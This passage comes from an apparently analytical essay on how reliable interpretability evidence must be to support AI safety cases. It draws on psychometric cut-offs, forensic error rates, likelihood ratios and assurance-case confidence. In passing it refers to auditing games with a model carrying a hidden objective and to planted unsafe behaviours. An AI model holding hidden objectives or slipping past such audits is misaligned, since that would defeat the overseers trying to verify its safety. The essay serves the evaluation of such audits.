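This rule is practical because a regulator can apply it without deciding which method is correct. But if most published methods share a mistake, the statement will pass even though it is wrong. The rule is also more lenient than it sounds, because with 80% agreement, two analyses drawn at random still give different statements about a third of the time.

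Companies could also exploit the rule, because they write the list of analyses. If 60 of 100 analyses agree, adding 100 near-copies of those 60 raises the share to 160 out of 200, or 80%. A vague enough statement would pass even without the added analyses. The share also excludes analyses that find no circuit. If it included them, the most common statement in Mahale's grid would have come from only 20% of the analyses. And the protocol doesn't require the company to file the most common statement, although Mahale presumably intended that.

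### What Nunnally wrote about 0.70

Psychologists often cite Jum Nunnally's 1978 textbook for the rule that a reliability of 0.70 is good enough. Lance, Butts and Michels (2006), in *The Sources of Four Commonly Reported Cutoff Criteria*, went back to the book and found that Nunnally had set different standards for different purposes:

| Purpose | Nunnally's standard |
|---|---|
| Early research, to save time and effort | 0.70 |
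| Basic research on correlations and group averages | 0.80 |
| Important decisions that depend on a specific score | 0.90 at least, preferably 0.95 |

Lance and colleagues searched 11 journals from 2000 to 2004 and found 40 articles that cited the book for the 0.70 rule. Only four of these concerned early research or the development of a new scale, while 26 applied the rule to basic or applied research in general.

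A decision to release a model resembles the case in the last row of the table, for which Nunnally found it "frightening to think that any measurement error is permitted". Nunnally reasoned from the standard error, the typical size of the error in one score. The standard error equals the standard deviation of observed scores multiplied by √(1 − reliability), so even at a reliability of 0.90 it is almost a third of that standard deviation.

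*Conceptions of Reliability Revisited* (2015) calls even the stricter rules misguided for judging individuals, because the standard error is what matters. For example, including thousands of edges that no analysis selects raises the reliability coefficient without making any score more precise.

In the invented study with ten prompt samples and four metrics, the coefficient was 0.80 and the standard error was about 1. An edge with a universe score one unit above the cut-off would fall below it in about one repetition in six, while an edge three units above would almost never fall below it. The coefficient is the same for both edges, so a developer whose argument depends on a particular edge should report how many standard errors that edge is from the cut-off.

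### Why the cut-offs are not interchangeable

| Cut-off | What has to agree | What varies between repetitions |
|---|---|---|
| Mean Jaccard index above 0.8 | Lists of edges | Prompts |
| Most common statement covers at least 1 − α | Short statements about the model | Every analytic choice on the company's list |
| Reliability of 0.90 | Scores | Whatever the team treated as random |

A finding can pass one of these cut-offs and fail another. The copying circuits in the largest Pythia model fell far short of a Jaccard index of 0.8, but the claim that disabling them stops the copying would have passed a rule like Mahale's, at least when the prompt changes. A company that could choose its cut-off after seeing the results would often find one that its finding passes.

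None of the three measures how often the finding is correct. Forensic science faced the same gap, with more immediate consequences.

### Known error rates in forensic science

In *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) reviewed methods for matching evidence such as fingerprints, hair and bullets to a source. It required a method to be repeatable (the same examiner gets the same result again), reproducible (other examiners get it too) and accurate. It also required that several groups had tested the method in circumstances suited to its intended use, and that their studies gave valid estimates of its accuracy (quoted in Temple Law School's *POTUS, PCAST and Forensics*).

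For methods that depend on human judgement, PCAST wanted "black-box" studies, in which many examiners work on realistic problems whose answers the researchers know. An addendum, PCAST (2017), rejected the argument that experience, professional standards or certification could replace such tests. PCAST found one well-designed study of matching bullets to a specific gun, but judged that the method fell short because nobody had reproduced the result. In another study, DNA tests showed that 11% of the hairs FBI examiners had found indistinguishable under a microscope came from different people.

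Fingerprint analysis met the standard. *PCAST recommends more forensic science* (2016) gives the method's error rate as 1 in 600, or 1 in 300 at the upper end of the confidence interval. PCAST did not set a single maximum error rate for all methods, because the acceptable rate depends on the context.

The design of the test matters as much as its size. According to PCAST, some firearms studies understated the rates of false matches and inconclusive results by more than 100-fold because the true source was always among the options. The auditing game whose only model had a hidden objective has a similar flaw.

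Kaminar, writing for prosecutors in Texas, points out that these studies estimate a method's error rate from the errors of individual analysts. An average across many analysts may not match the error rate of the one who testified. A safety case has the same problem if the published error rate comes from teams other than the one that did the analysis.

### Working back from the decision

An error rate lets a reviewer calculate how much reliability a decision needs. Suppose a team has a test that returns "clean" or "not clean" for a whole model. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) In some runs the result depends on the model. The test then returns "clean" for 95% of safe models and 5% of unsafe ones, and always gives the same answer for the same model. In the remaining runs, the result depends on accidents such as which prompts the team drew, and is no better than a coin toss. Let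 r be the share of runs in which the result depends on the model:

chance of "clean" for a safe model = 0.95r + 0.5(1 − r)

chance of "clean" for an unsafe model = 0.05r + 0.5(1 − r)

The likelihood ratio is the chance that a safe model gives a clean result divided by the chance that an unsafe model does. It measures how strongly a clean result favours "safe" over "unsafe". To use it, the reviewer needs a prior, the probability that the model is unsafe before anyone sees the result. With a prior of 10%, the odds are 9 to 1 that the model is safe, and a clean result multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio.

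| r | Likelihood ratio | Chance the model is unsafe after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 0.6% |
| 0.9 | 9.5 | 1.2% |
| 0.7 | 4.4 | 2.5% |
| 0.5 | 2.6 | 4.0% |

The acceptable chance depends on the costs. If releasing an unsafe model would be 99 times as bad as withholding a safe one, the developer should release only when the chance that the model is unsafe is below 1%. That means odds of 99 to 1. Starting from 9 to 1, the test must supply a ratio of 99/9, or 11. Solving the two equations for r gives:

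r = (L − 1) / [0.9 × (L + 1)]

where L is the required likelihood ratio. For a ratio of 11, r must be at least 0.93.

If the tolerance is 0.1%, the odds must reach 999 to 1, which requires a ratio of 111. No value of r is enough, because even a perfectly repeatable test has a ratio of only 19 when the same 5% of unsafe models pass it every time. To reach 111 with a single test, the team would have to cut that share below 0.9%. To show with 95% confidence that it had done so, the team would have to test about 350 unsafe models and catch every one, whereas the auditing game with four teams used one model.

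A second test might be easier to find. Two tests of this design, each with an r of 0.92, would together give a ratio above 111 if their errors were unrelated.

Even 0.1% is lax by some standards. The safety case sketch by Buhl, Sett and colleagues required the yearly chance of an event that kills 1,000 people to be below one in ten million. If an unsafe model had a 1% chance per year of causing such an event, the chance that the model is unsafe would have to be below one in 100,000, and the ratio would have to be about 11,000.

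### Why r is not a reliability coefficient

A developer can't use a coefficient for a circuit's edges as r in this calculation, because that coefficient describes differences between edges inside one model, while r describes a verdict on the whole model. Edge scores might be very stable even if the verdict depends on an unstable last step, such as an analyst's judgement about what the circuit does.

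The two would differ even if the team calculated Eρ² for the verdicts, with models as the objects of measurement. If half the models are unsafe, Eρ² for a single run equals r², so an r of 0.93 gives an Eρ² of 0.86. If only 10% are unsafe, the same test has an Eρ² of 0.74, because the models differ less from one another, yet it is just as useful for judging a particular model. In the evenly split set, Nunnally's minimum of 0.90 would be enough for the 1% tolerance and 0.80 would not, but other invented numbers would give a different answer.

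The team can estimate r more directly by repeating the whole analysis and counting how often two runs on the same model give the same verdict:

agreement = (1 + r²) / 2

An r of 0.93 means two runs agree about 93% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that agreement is at least that high, the team would need about 41 pairs of runs with no disagreements. If human analysts did the runs, the 41 pairs would cost far more than any published interpretability audit.

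Repeating a test can make up for a low r. With an r of 0.7, taking the majority verdict of five runs raises the likelihood ratio from 4.4 to 12.5, which is enough to meet the 1% tolerance. Requiring all five runs to be clean raises it to 18.9, but a safe model would pass only 42% of the time.

Like averaging, repeating a test removes only the errors that vary between runs. If the accidental results come from a metric that every run uses, all five runs will get the same accidental result and the ratio will stay at 4.4. No number of runs can raise the ratio above 19, because some unsafe models pass every time.

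### The same test in different uses

The required r is much lower when a finding is only a lead, or one of several lines of evidence. The table still assumes a prior of 10%. Because the hypothetical test makes both kinds of mistake equally often, a "not clean" result supports "unsafe" as strongly as a clean result supports "safe".

| Use | Condition for acting | Likelihood ratio needed | Minimum r |
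|---|---|---|---|
| A lead | Chance of "unsafe" rises to 20% | 2.25 | 0.43 |
| One of several lines of evidence, where the others supply a ratio of 4 | Chance of "unsafe" falls to 1% | 2.75 | 0.52 |
| Proof of presence | "Unsafe" becomes as likely as "safe" | 9 | 0.89 |
| Proof of absence | Chance of "unsafe" falls to 1% | 11 | 0.93 |
| Proof of absence, stricter | Chance of "unsafe" falls to 0.1% | 111 | None is enough |

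A test that does no better than chance in half of cases is therefore reliable enough to help an auditor choose what to look at next. It is also nearly reliable enough to serve as supporting evidence, if the other evidence fails for different reasons.

In this example, proving that a mechanism is present requires almost as high an r as proving that it is absent, but presence is easier to prove in practice. A team can experiment on a mechanism it has found, and each successful check raises the likelihood ratio. If the team has found nothing, it can only search again, ideally by a different method.

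### Confidence in a chain of claims

The test result is usually only one step in a safety case. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby describe Assurance 2.0, their method for building such cases and judging how much confidence they justify. They first require each claim to follow deductively from the claims and evidence beneath it. They also search for "defeaters", reasons why the argument might fail. They want the case to be "indefeasible", meaning that they are confident no remaining doubt could change the decision. They assign probabilities only to arguments that have passed these checks.

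A safety argument uses evidence in two steps. A developer first states what it measured, such as "we found a circuit of 400 edges with a faithfulness of 0.87". It then argues for something useful, such as "disabling this circuit stops the behaviour". The second step can depend on a condition, called a side-claim, such as that other prompts and metrics would have led to the same conclusion. A reliability study is evidence for that side-claim. According to *Assurance 2.0* (2020), the weight of evidence depends on how well it distinguishes a claim from a counterclaim. One measure Bloomfield and Rushby use for this is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio like the one calculated above.

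When a safety claim depends on several components, confidence in the claim can be much lower than confidence in each component. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) assessed a small part of a safety case about AI-assisted cyberattacks, with seven components that all had to hold. For 95% confidence in the conclusion, they needed about 99.3% confidence in each component, which they expected to be extremely difficult to reach. They used two rules that Assurance 2.0 recommended at the time, one that multiplies the confidence in the components and one that adds up the doubts about them.

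In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) no longer recommend either rule for general use, because the right calculation depends on how the claims support the conclusion. Multiplication is still correct when each claim builds on the one before. Suppose a developer is 90% confident that a circuit produces a harmful behaviour, 95% confident that, if it does, the safeguard disables the circuit, and 80% confident that, if both are true, no backup route exists. The developer's confidence that the safeguard works is then 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.80, or 68%. To reach 99%, the developer would need about 99.7% confidence at each step. GPT-2 small's backup heads suggest that the claim about backup routes would be the hardest to support.

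When two lines of evidence support the same claim and their errors are unrelated, the combined doubt is the product of their separate doubts. If each justifies 90% confidence, the combined doubt is 0.10 × 0.10, or 1%, so confidence rises to 99%. But confidence stays at 90% if both always miss the same problems. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest calculating both figures when nobody knows how far the errors overlap.

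One of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples mishandles uncertainty about whether two pieces of evidence are independent. Testing gives 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and an automated analysis gives 90%. Together they give 99.5% if they are independent. Bloomfield and Rushby then multiply this by their 90% confidence that the two are adequately diverse and independent, which leaves just under 90%, so adding the analysis appears to make the case weaker than testing alone. If only the independence is in doubt, the reviewer can still rely on the 95% from testing, and the combined figure should be about 99%.

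A third rule takes a weighted average of confidence across claims that cover separate hazards. The average can hide a weak claim. If 20 hazards are weighted equally, and confidence is 95% for 19 of them and 10% for the last, the average is 91%. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that nobody would accept the weak claim as true in the logical check, so the argument would never reach this calculation. That depends on how much confidence reviewers require before they accept a claim, and Barrett and colleagues note that Assurance 2.0 leaves its users to set that threshold. Aviation and car manufacturing have standards for how much assurance each level of risk requires, but Barrett and colleagues found no equivalent for advanced AI.

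### Are the priors just guesses?

The obvious objection to all these calculations is that nobody knows the prior. In the invented example, a small change in the prior can change the answer completely:

| Prior chance that the model is unsafe | Likelihood ratio needed for a 1% tolerance | Minimum r |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.0 | 0.38 |
| 5% | 5.2 | 0.75 |
| 10% | 11 | 0.93 |
| 20% | 25 | None is enough |

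Two reasonable reviewers could easily start from 5% and 20%, in which case one would accept a moderately reliable test and the other would reject a perfectly repeatable one.

Many safety professionals distrust such numbers. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 viewed quantitative confidence methods negatively and only one viewed them positively. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge the danger, citing the Challenger space shuttle, whose managers relied on numerical risk estimates despite their engineers' concerns about the seals. But vague words can mislead too. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, officials interpreted "fair chance" in different ways.

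Aviation also depends on priors. Critical failures in airliners must be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours, and demonstrating that by testing alone would take around 115,000 years. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, if engineers know only that a system has run for n hours without failure, they can infer only about a 50% chance that it will run for another n. If they are already 95% confident that it has no critical faults, the same test lets them expect about 10n more hours without failure. They have to justify that 95% with evidence about the design, which Bloomfield and Rushby say requires near-complete understanding of how the system works. Nobody understands a large language model that well, and interpretability is supposed to provide that understanding, so a developer can't use a confident prior to excuse weak interpretability evidence without saying where the confidence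 came from.

Barrett and colleagues tried to make the guesses more consistent by asking 50 copies of a small language model, each playing an expert, to estimate probabilities over several rounds. On 100 forecasting questions, the panel was better calibrated than the human forecasts used for comparison. Their method gives more weight to the simulated experts whose answers change least between rounds, on the assumption that consistent forecasters are more credible. But a simulated expert can give the same wrong answer in every round, and 50 copies of one model may share the same mistake.

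A developer can avoid choosing a prior by reporting the likelihood ratio and the highest prior at which the finding would be sufficient. With an r of 0.9 and a tolerance of 1%, that prior is 8.8%. A reviewer can then accept the finding if they think the probability that the model is unsafe is lower than 8.8%, or ask for further evidence if they think it is higher.

The likelihood ratio also depends on a guess, which may be harder to defend than the prior. The test's 5% miss rate would have to be measured on models with planted behaviours, which may be easier to detect than natural ones. If the test missed 20% of naturally unsafe models, its ratio would be 4.75 instead of 19, even if it were perfectly repeatable. A reviewer who started with a 10% probability that the model is unsafe would then lower it to 0.6% after the model passed, when the correct figure would be 2.3%.
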